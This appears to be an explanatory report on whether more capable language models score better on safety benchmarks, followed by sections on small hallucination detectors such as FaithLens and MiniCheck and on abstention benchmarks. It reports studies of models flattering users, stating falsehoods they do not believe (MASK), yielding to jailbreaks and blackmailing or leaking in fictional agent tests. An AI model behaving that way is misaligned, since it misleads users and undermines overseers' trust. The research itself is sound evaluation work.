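Across the four models, capability has a rank correlation of 0.8 with truthfulness and −0.8 with resistance to flattery. With 1 as the lowest rank, the models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability, 2, 1, 3, 4 on truthfulness, and 3, 4, 2, 1 on resistance to flattery. The squared differences from the capability ranks add up to 2 for truthfulness, which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, and to 18 for resistance to flattery, which gives 1 − 108/60 = −0.8.

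With four models, a random order would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. Chance is much less likely to produce a correlation that high among 26 models, but eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen1.5, so they are far from independent. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. If model D had scored 95 on truthfulness instead of 60, the correlation would be the same.

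### What Ren and colleagues found

Ren and colleagues give correlations as percentages, so 80% means 0.8, and they call anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The last column uses training compute instead of the capability score, for the 21 chat models with available compute estimates.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
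|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Solves reading problems written to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Picks the true answer over common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Writes replies that a judging model rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
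| GCG | Resists jailbreaks that add an optimised string of text | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoids stereotyped guesses when the text gives no answer | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks that another model refines | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
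| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

The premise holds for only some properties. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, though small changes to a test can alter whether it does. In the half of BBQ where the text contains the answer, the correlation with capability was 76.8%, because a model that reads well will get those questions right. On TruthfulQA, when chat models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, the correlation fell to 32.8% for truthfulness alone, because a weak model can score well with truthful replies such as "I have no comment". It was 72.9% when the answers also had to be informative.

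Tests of adversarial robustness, meaning performance on inputs designed to cause mistakes, also gave mixed results. On AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading rewording to ordinary language questions, the correlation with capability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% on the questions without the attacks, so the attacks barely changed what the test measured. On the three jailbreak tests, more capable models did somewhat worse. These three results are not fully independent, because *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which reused the data, reports that the tests rank models in clearly similar orders.

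The strongest negative correlations between capability and safety concerned misuse. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for making weapons or attacking computers, and the researchers reversed its scores so that knowing less counts as safer. The reversed scores' correlations with capability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. This knowledge helps a guard model recognise dangerous requests, but it is a hazard in a model that answers users unless training or another safeguard keeps the model from sharing it.

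Hallucination and rule-following matter more directly to the choice between specialists and generalists. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content, the correlation with capability was 89.1% for dialogue, 34.2% for summaries and 18.4% for question answering. On RuLES, which tests whether a model keeps to stated rules, the correlation was 41.6% for straightforward cases and 16.1% when a user tried to trick the model into breaking them. A more capable model may therefore understand a policy better without being much harder to trick.

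Calibration shows how much can depend on the choice of metric. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. For chat models, the researchers compared two measures of calibration with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, instead of with the capability score. The correlation was 20.1% for root mean square (RMS) calibration error and 95.5% for the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the outcomes. The Brier score has two parts:

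Brier score = squared calibration error + average of [accuracy × (1 − accuracy)] at each confidence level

RMS calibration error is the square root of only the calibration term in the Brier score. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second model's better Brier score (0.09 versus 0.24, where lower is better) comes entirely from being right more often.

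### Knowledge and propensity

Ren and colleagues tentatively explain the split in the ethics results. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do. More capable models know more, but a model can know that an answer is false and still give it to please the user. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation for each new test.

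*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, measures accuracy and honesty separately in the same test. The researchers put models in situations that encouraged a false statement, then asked about the same facts neutrally to establish what each model believed. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with the accuracy of those beliefs and −59.9% with honesty, the share of cases in which the model did not contradict its own belief. Part of the negative correlation may come from ignorance, because a model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot count as lying about it.

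Greater capability can also make a model look safer without changing its propensities. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports tests of models that plan a robot's actions. From Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-405B, the share of plans that the robot could carry out rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while a separate measure of safety awareness rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The overall safety rate was almost exactly the product of these two figures. It rose from about 0.2% to 27%, mostly because more plans worked.

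If the distinction holds, generalists should have a bigger advantage in judging text than in producing it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on judging in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which asked 20 models whether records of an AI agent's actions were unsafe. The models' MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares, the share of unsafe records classified correctly and the share of harmless ones. The correlation with the harmless share alone was only 0.16. More knowledgeable models were mainly better at catching unsafe records and little better at recognizing harmless ones.

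### Why the correlation does not show that scale causes safety

Besides capability, models differ in their training data, how much work their developers put into safety, and when they were released. Suppose one developer's small and large models score 40 and 38 on a safety test, and a second developer's small and large models, both more capable than the first developer's, score 70 and 68. The rank correlation between capability and safety across all four is 0.6, even though each developer's larger model scores lower on safety than its smaller one.

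*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that larger models were safer within the Gemma family but less safe within the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that larger open models broke safety rules less often overall, with a correlation of −0.36 between size and violations across 46 models. Llama models with 70 billion parameters still had high violation rates, which the paper attributes to the developer's training choices.

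Wang and colleagues calculated how capability correlated with safe behavior among each developer's models, for six developers that had at least four models in their sample. The average correlation was −0.14 with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios and 0.26 with resisting jailbreaks. These figures are rough because each developer contributed only a few models, but they give little support to the idea that capability alone makes a model behave well.

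Test format may also explain part of the correlation. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that a shared scoring format was a better predictor than a shared subject of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. TruthfulQA and many capability benchmarks are multiple-choice, so some of their agreement could reflect skill at multiple-choice questions.

These correlations also don't show whether a developer should choose a small specialist or a larger general model, because Ren and colleagues compared only general models. Even if capability and safety were perfectly correlated among those models, a small model trained for the property might still beat a more capable one without that training, as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b beat gpt-oss-120b on OpenAI's policy test.

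### Evidence from newer models

The 26 chat models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed how they train models to refuse and to reason. Nobody appears to have published an exact repetition of the method on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, by Desai and colleagues, covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks but did not calculate an overall capability score. In that study, rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, whether positively or negatively, with capability rankings than with rankings on other kinds of safety test. The difference was small, at 0.04 for models released before October 2024 and 0.06 for later ones.

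Refusal did not follow the same pattern. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores for refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones had a correlation of −0.42. Safety training can also break the link between capability and a safety score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. On a reversed scale like the one in *Safetywashing*, where lower accuracy counts as safer, the model would look safe because it refused, regardless of what it knew.

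Wang and colleagues show how unstable these correlations can be. They measured capability with two knowledge tests. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44, but it was −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40 models. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 when they expanded the sample to 41 models. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

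Tests of AI agents, which use software or other tools, also disagree. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that more capable models were safer when operating a computer, especially among closed models, but the comparison leaves out tasks the model failed to complete. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents turn to dangerous capabilities, the correlation between safety and users' ratings of general quality was only about 0.10.

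The newest comparison, *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), suggests that upgrading to a more capable model may not improve safety. It uses human-rights scenarios to score 15 models separately on capability and on avoiding harm. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the harm-avoidance score by 0.09. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score, 1.06 points above Kimi K2.6, but was barely better than Kimi K2.6 at avoiding harm.

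## Detecting hallucinations with small trained models

Larger models judge text better partly because they know more. That advantage should shrink in detecting faithfulness hallucinations, because the detector is given a document containing the relevant facts and decides whether it supports a claim. For example, if a news report gives a company's revenue for 2023 and a model's summary attributes that figure to 2024, the detector can catch the error by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about the company.

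These detectors check whether a document supports a claim. Si and colleagues, who built the FaithLens detector, count a claim as supported if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A claim that contradicts the document is a hallucination, and so is a claim that the document doesn't support, even if it is true.

Much of the research on small detectors uses LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 datasets of this kind. The datasets include news summaries, meeting summaries, answers from search engines and other text, most of it written by models. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* argues for small detectors because an answer may contain many sentences, and finding the wrong one means running the detector many times. With GPT-4 as the detector, checking an answer could easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it. Running the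 benchmark cost as much as $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model.

### MiniCheck

MiniCheck, a family of detectors from 2024, was the first well-known sign that a small model could match the best general models at this task. Realistic errors with reliable labels were scarce, so its developers used a larger model to write training data in two ways. The larger model took a claim and wrote documents in which checking it required several facts from several sentences. It also wrote claims based on human-written documents, and the developers paired each claim with portions of its document. Some portions leave out a sentence needed to support the claim, so the detector has to look for missing evidence as well as contradictions.

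A later version of MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 35,000 examples, including synthetic ones from Llama-3.1-405B. It ranked first when it was added to the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. The leaderboard's makers credited the choice of training data. However, MiniCheck returns only a verdict, so users have to work out what is wrong with a flagged claim. Its accuracy also varied a lot between datasets.

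### Training FaithLens

FaithLens, whose training the first section outlined, addresses both weaknesses. Si and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 52,000 public examples with existing labels, the same data that an earlier detector called FactCG had used. They set aside 16,714 of the harder examples for reinforcement learning. For each of the other 35,554, the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, wrote out its reasoning, a short explanation for the user and a verdict. Three filters then reduced the set:

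1. The label filter dropped every example on which the teacher's verdict differed from the existing label. It removed 14,258 examples.
2. The explanation filter measured the base model's perplexity on the correct label, first with the teacher's reasoning alone and then with the explanation added. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. The filter kept an example only if adding the explanation lowered the perplexity, and it removed 4,363 examples.
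3. The diversity filter grouped similar pairs of documents and claims into ten clusters and took the most central pair from each. It then put the candidate example into the base model's prompt as a demonstration. The candidate survived if it lowered the perplexity of the correct label for at least five of the ten central pairs. This removed 5,004 examples.

Filtering left 11,929 examples, about a third of the original number. The first filter, which discards examples where the teacher's verdict disagrees with the label, removed 40%. That is a high share for a teacher that later scored 84.4 on the test tasks. Some of the training examples come from ANLI, for which crowdworkers wrote statements intended to fool a model, and others may have had wrong labels. A disagreement doesn't show whether the teacher or the label is wrong, so the filter discards both kinds of error, and many of the hardest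 examples with them. Si and colleagues recognise that this can leave too many easy examples, and they added the diversity filter partly to compensate.

After fine-tuning on this set, the model went through reinforcement learning. It wrote seven answers for each pair of document and claim, and each answer could earn the three points described earlier, for its verdict, explanation and format. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the seven rewards and makes the better answers more likely. If five answers earn three points and two earn only two because their explanations were misleading, the model becomes more likely to write answers like the five. If all seven earn the same, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so very easy examples are of little use at this stage.

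An explanation gets a point if it leads an untuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the correct verdict. The test works only if the model reading the explanation is weak. When Si and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Think instead, the explanations' quality score fell from 90.4 to 86.5, probably because a strong model can reach the correct verdict even when the explanation is bad.

The finished explanations seem to do more than state the right verdict, although in principle that alone could earn the point. Three people compared them with GPT-4o's on 120 items and found FaithLens more informative on 47% and GPT-4o on 12%, with the rest tied. GPT-4o's explanations were slightly more readable. The automatic quality scores cover only items that the model classified correctly, so they are no evidence about the explanations that accompany wrong verdicts. Those explanations could do the most harm, by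 persuading a user that a false alarm is real.

### What the training achieved

The main test covers the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets and HoVer, whose claims may depend on facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. The score is macro-F1 across supported and unsupported claims. The cost column gives the price of checking about 1,200 items.

| Model | Average macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens, 8B | 86.4 | $0.1 |
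| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think (teacher) | 84.4 | $1.2 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.8 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 80.7 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain fine-tuning | 79.1 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-405B, untuned | 75.8 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untuned | 70.1 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 56.3 | not given |

Among the untuned Llama models, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters added 19.5 points. Plain fine-tuning of the smallest model on all 52,000 examples, without the explanations or filters, added 22.8 points. The rest of the FaithLens recipe added another 7.3. Most of the gain from training therefore came from ordinary labelled data, so a team that can't run reinforcement learning could still get much of the benefit.

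The filters and the reinforcement learning both improved the average, which was 81.2 without any filtering and 82.6 without reinforcement learning. Removing only the explanation filter lowered it by just 0.6 points, as expected, since that filter was mainly meant to improve the explanations. The recipe also worked on Qwen2.5 models, raising a 3-billion-parameter model from 73.3 to 83.4 and a 7-billion-parameter model from 73.9 to 84.9. An untuned model with 32 billion parameters scored only 73.1.

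FaithLens also scored 2 points higher than its teacher, a modest lead given the size of the test. The label filter helped, as did reinforcement learning, which gave it correct answers that did not depend on the teacher.

FaithLens's lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.2 is too small to be meaningful. Si and colleagues took their test items from a collection that Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had cleaned of bad labels in *Verifying the Verifiers*. By that paper's counts, there are about 1,260 items across the twelve tasks, and eleven of the tasks have between 83 and 93 each. A rough calculation puts the standard error of a model's average at about 1 point. Three or four different answers could have erased the gap. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the twelve tasks, and FaithLens on four. FaithLens has the higher average mainly because it did much better on summaries of meetings (87.2 to 79.8) and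 on one set of news summaries (79.0 to about 73). The GPT-5.2 version dates from December 2025, so the result doesn't show how FaithLens compares with later general models.

The cost difference is much larger than any uncertainty about accuracy. FaithLens was about 150 times cheaper than GPT-5.2, but only 12 times cheaper than its teacher. The FaithLens cost estimate assumes a GPU rented at $0.80 an hour, so a company that left the GPU idle for much of the day would pay more per check. FaithLens also writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so it is slower than a detector of the same size that returns only a label.

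### Whether the comparison is fair

A benchmark can rank detectors wrongly if its labels are wrong. Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They ran four general models on every item and kept the items where at least one model's answer differed from the label. Another model then checked whether the reasoning behind that answer was complete, coherent and sound. Two of the researchers examined each of the 344 items that remained.

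The label was wrong in 117 of these cases, and the item was ambiguous in 159. The generalist was clearly mistaken in only 68, or one in five. Across the whole collection, 6.7% of items had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous item, a betting company said that an offensive tweet was a joke and that it had meant no offence. The claim was that the company had apologised, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that was an apology. The worst affected dataset, a set of summaries of CNN articles, had 47 unsupported claims before the cleaning and 21 afterwards.

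These corrections put OpenAI's o1 ahead of MiniCheck, a much smaller specialist model. Among nine models tested without examples in their prompts, MiniCheck ranked second on the original labels with a macro-F1 of 73.4, just ahead of o1 at 72.7. On the corrected labels, MiniCheck's score rose to 81.2 but it fell to fifth, while o1 moved up to second with 85.4.

The cleaning may favour generalists somewhat. A label could change only if at least one of the four generalists disagreed with it, so any error all four missed remains. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking for this reason, but other generalists may make similar errors. Still, people made the final decisions, and the cleaned labels are probably a better guide than the originals.

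Most earlier comparisons had given general models only an instruction. Seo and colleagues also gave them nine worked examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory", and eleven of the twelve models improved. GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3 across the cleaned collection, and o1 reached 88.7, the best result of any model. The choice of examples made little difference to GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine.

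Si and colleagues responded to this criticism by testing two general models with examples. GPT-4o improved from 76.1 to 82.5 and o1 from 76.8 to 85.1, but both still scored below FaithLens. They report no such result for GPT-5.2, which would have overtaken FaithLens with a gain of just one point.

The two papers report different scores for the same models, which is a more serious problem. Si and colleagues copied the scores of models that Seo and colleagues had already tested, but the copied scores are well below those Seo and colleagues report on the cleaned labels. The table averages the published scores for the same twelve tasks.

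| Model | Score in Si and colleagues' main comparison | Seo and colleagues, cleaned labels, no examples | Seo and colleagues, cleaned labels, nine examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 83.3 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.8 | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.6 | 86.9 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3 | 61.7 | 74.1 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 85.1 | not tested |

Most of the copied scores are close to the results on the uncleaned labels. On HoVer, for example, o1 scores 79.9 in the FaithLens comparison, while Seo and colleagues report 79.5 before cleaning and 84.6 after. If FaithLens was scored on cleaned labels and these models were not, much of its lead over them comes from the labels. On the cleaned labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was level with FaithLens without any examples, and o1, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were ahead of it when given examples. ClearCheck,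 an 8-billion-parameter specialist that Seo and colleagues trained, averaged 86.3, practically the same as FaithLens.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 avoids this problem because Si and colleagues ran that model themselves under the same conditions as FaithLens. The table also shows that nine examples in the prompt raised the untuned Llama-3.1-8B to 74.1, so more than half of the 30-point gain from fine-tuning was available without any training. The prompted model has to read the examples again with every claim, but a fair test of a specialist should still include a prompted base model.

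Small detectors are also weaker on complex formats such as financial tables and structured data, which the twelve tasks do little to reveal. Seo and colleagues' collection includes CoverBench, which involves these formats. On its cleaned labels, MiniCheck scored 60.0 and o1 with examples scored 78.5. The FaithLens test leaves out CoverBench but includes HoVer, on which MiniCheck scored 76.8 and o1 scored 87.9.

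More suitable training data can close part of this gap. For ClearCheck, Seo and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, ask a question about it and answer that question from another article. Repeating this produced chains of facts, which the model combined into claims. To create claims that the sources did not support, the researchers removed some of the articles or changed a detail. Trained on 25,200 of these examples plus ANLI, ClearCheck scored 84.3 on HoVer, close to the better generalists. It scored only 67.9 on CoverBench, so learning to combine facts from several articles was not enough for tables and structured data.

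### Detecting errors without a document

A detector of factual hallucinations has no document to consult and must rely on its own knowledge, which should favour large models. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese that can be used to compare this task with one in which the evidence is provided.

In one part of the benchmark, language models altered facts in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions. The detector receives the altered text without the original. In another part, the researchers inserted an error, such as a misread search result, into the record of an AI agent's work. The record contains the agent's instructions and the results from its tools, so the detector can find the error by comparing different sections of the record.

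Models could also answer "uncertain" for half a point, so a model that always gave this answer would score 50%. The table gives selected English results in percent. The middle column is an F1 score for finding the altered words.

| Model | Recognising altered passages | Locating the altered words | Recognising errors in agent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 42.9 | 72.4 |
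| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5 | 25.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.1 | 22.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 25.4 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 23.7 | 52.8 |

Without a document, the small models were barely better than chance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 31 points ahead of Qwen3-8B. On agent records, the same two models were less than 6 points apart. This fits the idea that size matters less when the model is given the evidence, although Llama-3.1-8B did badly on both tasks. Scores may also be closer together on the agent task because it was hard for all the models, and most scored about 50% on it in Chinese. Its labels are also less reliable. People who checked 100 samples from each subset judged only 84% of the alterations to Chinese agent records valid, compared with 98% for both languages in the text tasks.

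Qiu and colleagues also found that models that hallucinate less when writing tend to be better at locating errors in other text. They suggest that both abilities rely on the same factual knowledge. If so, a small model trained only to detect factual hallucinations is at a disadvantage that labelled examples cannot fully remove, because a few thousand of them teach it very few facts.

Giving the model web search results is a more direct remedy, since the model can again compare a claim with a source. In tests on five Qwen3 models, search improved the detection, location and correction of hallucinations, generally by more than longer reasoning did. Weaker models gained the most, but some still did worse than the best models without search. The search results were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant, and weaker models were less able to pick out what they needed.

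### Do trained detectors work on new data?

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered examples from their benchmark, HaluCheck, to test whether small models could learn to spot errors. Both models improved on separate HaluCheck items and on an outside set of Chinese questions, but got worse on outside tests of English text and agent records. Since the training data contained little new knowledge relevant to the test items, the researchers think the models mainly learned to recognise typical patterns of alteration. These patterns help only when new errors resemble those in the training data.

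FaithLens did much better on unfamiliar data. It was trained on ANLI and synthetic examples, and tested on data that included real errors from summaries, search engines and question-answering systems. It improved on its base model in all twelve tasks, by 14 to 46 points. Its scores also varied less across tasks than those of any other model in the comparison, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 5.9 for GPT-5.2 and 7.5 for MiniCheck.

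The difference between the two tasks probably explains much of this. Comparing a claim with a document is similar work whether the document is a news story or the minutes of a meeting. Without a document, a detector may have to rely on how false statements tend to look, which changes with the subject and the model that wrote them. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also differ in training methods and amount of data. All twelve FaithLens tasks are in English, so they don't test whether the detector works in other languages.

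### Detectors that read activations

A probe can be far smaller than FaithLens. It classifies activations that a model has already computed, so it doesn't need a second language model. Many papers report that probes detect hallucinations well, but *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues that much of this success comes from flaws in the benchmarks. It tests 22 detection methods, most of them based on activations, on six datasets.

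In four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the researchers supplied the model with text containing a correct answer and a hallucinated one, rather than having it write the answers being judged. A probe may then pick up differences in wording that are unrelated to whether the model would have made the mistake itself. To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that uses no activations and compares the words of the hallucinated and reference answers, giving more weight to rare words. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.98.

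The baseline measures how well a dataset's labels can be predicted from patterns in the dataset itself. A probe with a similar score on the same dataset may have learned nothing about hallucination. The baseline can't be used as a detector because it needs the reference answer, which nobody has in practice.

For example, the researchers' own probe, DRIFT, measures how activations change between four of the model's upper layers. It had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, but this fell to 0.62 when the researchers repeated the test with answers the model had written itself. The table compares the text baseline with four of the methods, all using Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA is a 2023 probe that reads a single layer. The activation-variance method measures how much the activations differ across ten answers to the same prompt, and SelfCheckGPT checks ten answers for contradictions.

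| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

HaluBench and RAGTruth contain answers that models wrote freely and that were labelled afterwards. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA each averaged about 0.88 across twelve models from 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and model size made little difference. Even on HaluBench, the text baseline reached 0.77, so wording may account for some of their success.

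RAGTruth is a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, in which experts labelled the errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, which would mean none was much better than chance. But their results table lists 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for another method, PRISM, and one method could not run on this dataset. They do not discuss the 0.78, which would be the best result by a wide margin if it is correct.

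The test was also small. The researchers held back about 100 of the 500 RAGTruth answers for testing, and only about 31 of those belonged to the smaller class. With so few, a probe no better than chance could score anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62, and a modestly useful probe could easily score in the same range. DRIFT also had to learn from only 400 examples, each described by more than 49,000 numbers. The results are good evidence against a strong, easily learned signal in this setting, but they do not establish that activations contain no useful signal.

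Detectors that read the text do well on items from the same source. FaithLens had a macro-F1 of 86.8 on its RAGTruth task, MiniCheck 86.9 and GPT-5.2 89.2. This test is not equivalent to the probes' test, because these models judged single claims from the cleaned collection, while the probes judged whole answers. Still, detectors can clearly find RAGTruth's errors by comparing the answer with the document.

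The probes may have failed because the activations came from the wrong model. Si and colleagues describe RAGTruth as a collection of answers from a range of language models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the text of each prompt and answer through Llama-3.3-70B and recorded its activations. If other models wrote the labelled answers, the probes had access only to how Llama processed another model's mistakes, and not to any sign of uncertainty in the model that made them.

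### Probes on other datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each of the six datasets in turn and tested it on the other five. The probe trained on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.725 on HaluBench, but none of the other 29 combinations scored above 0.61. The probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.804 on its own dataset, but between 0.48 and 0.60 on the others.

Some results were well below chance. The probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.307 on HaluBench, which means it usually gave correct answers a higher hallucination score than wrong ones. Reversing its scores would have raised the AUROC to 0.693, so the activations evidently contained something related to the labels, but the direction of that relationship changed between the two datasets. For a user, this is worse than a probe that performs at chance, because it would tend to flag correct answers and miss wrong ones.

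These figures need some caution, because DRIFT's scores on its own training datasets are lower here than in the main results, where it reached 0.915 on HaluBench. The researchers do not explain the difference. Accuracy also fell on datasets left out of training in Fomin's tests of probes for malicious prompts, but the fall is much steeper for hallucinations.

Retraining a probe at least takes little data and computing time. DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best performance with about 250 labelled examples, and the calculation takes about a second or less per prompt once the activations are available. A company could therefore train a new probe for each product and each model it uses, but each time it would need people who can tell whether an answer is right to label new answers from its own model. FaithLens needs no access to the answering model's activations, so a company can keep the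 same detector when it changes that model.

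## Training models to say they do not know

FaithLens and the other detectors check answers after a model has written them. A developer can also try to stop the answering model from producing factual hallucinations, which are false claims a model makes from its own memory. The model can learn more facts, or it can learn to abstain, which means declining to answer when it does not know. Storing more facts takes more parameters, which favours large models, but a small model that recognised the limits of its knowledge might give as few false answers as a large one by abstaining.

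### Knowing more and guessing less

A benchmark called AA-Omniscience scores knowledge and guessing separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions, which an automated system built on GPT-5 wrote from authoritative sources on 42 topics. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate has a smaller denominator:

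hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions the model failed to get right, so the rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. This differs from the share of the model's answers that are false, as an invented example with 100 questions and no partly correct answers shows. The index in the last row is the benchmark's overall score, 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions.

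| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 32 | 0 |
| Not attempted | 20 | 48 | 100 |
| Hallucination rate | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 32 ÷ 80 = 40% | 0 ÷ 100 = 0% |
| False share of answers given | 25% | 62% | no answers |
| Index | 40 | −12 | 0 |

Model B has a lower hallucination rate than model A but gives 12 more false answers, because it lacks the answer to twice as many questions. Model C has a perfect rate but is useless. The index does not fully solve this problem. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

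The published scores for two Claude models show why one number is not enough to compare them. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and, going by its hallucination rate of 26%, about 22% incorrectly. Haiku gave fewer false answers, but well over half of the answers it gave were wrong, so users had more reason to doubt them than Opus's answers.

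### What changes with size

Among models with publicly available weights, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. TruthfulQA scores, by contrast, rose with capability in tests by Ren and colleagues. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the benchmark, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B. Its hallucination rate of 51% was among the lowest, and it scored higher on the index than versions of Kimi K2 that were larger and more accurate. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also scored higher on the index than other models of its size or larger.

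In more recent results, small models rank near the top for low hallucination rates. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a version of its AA-Omniscience test without the questions that had become too easy. The results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists two Google models first, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, both at 4%. The 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%. Before the change, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for the 1-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small can probably answer few of the questions correctly, so it may resemble model C in the example. The ranking also doesn't describe how these models were trained, so it can't show whether abstention training produced their low rates.

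The model with the highest accuracy, Claude Fable 5.2, seems to guess much more. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and scored 67 on the index, so it answered about 12% incorrectly. That implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, or anywhere from 51% to 63% given rounding in the published scores. LFM3-1.7B cannot have answered more than 8% of the questions incorrectly, so the two models differ much less in how often they give false answers than in their hallucination rates.

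Large models can also learn to guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had reduced the guessing rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Researchers can therefore no longer assume that a large general model has had no abstention training.

### From fixed labels to rewards

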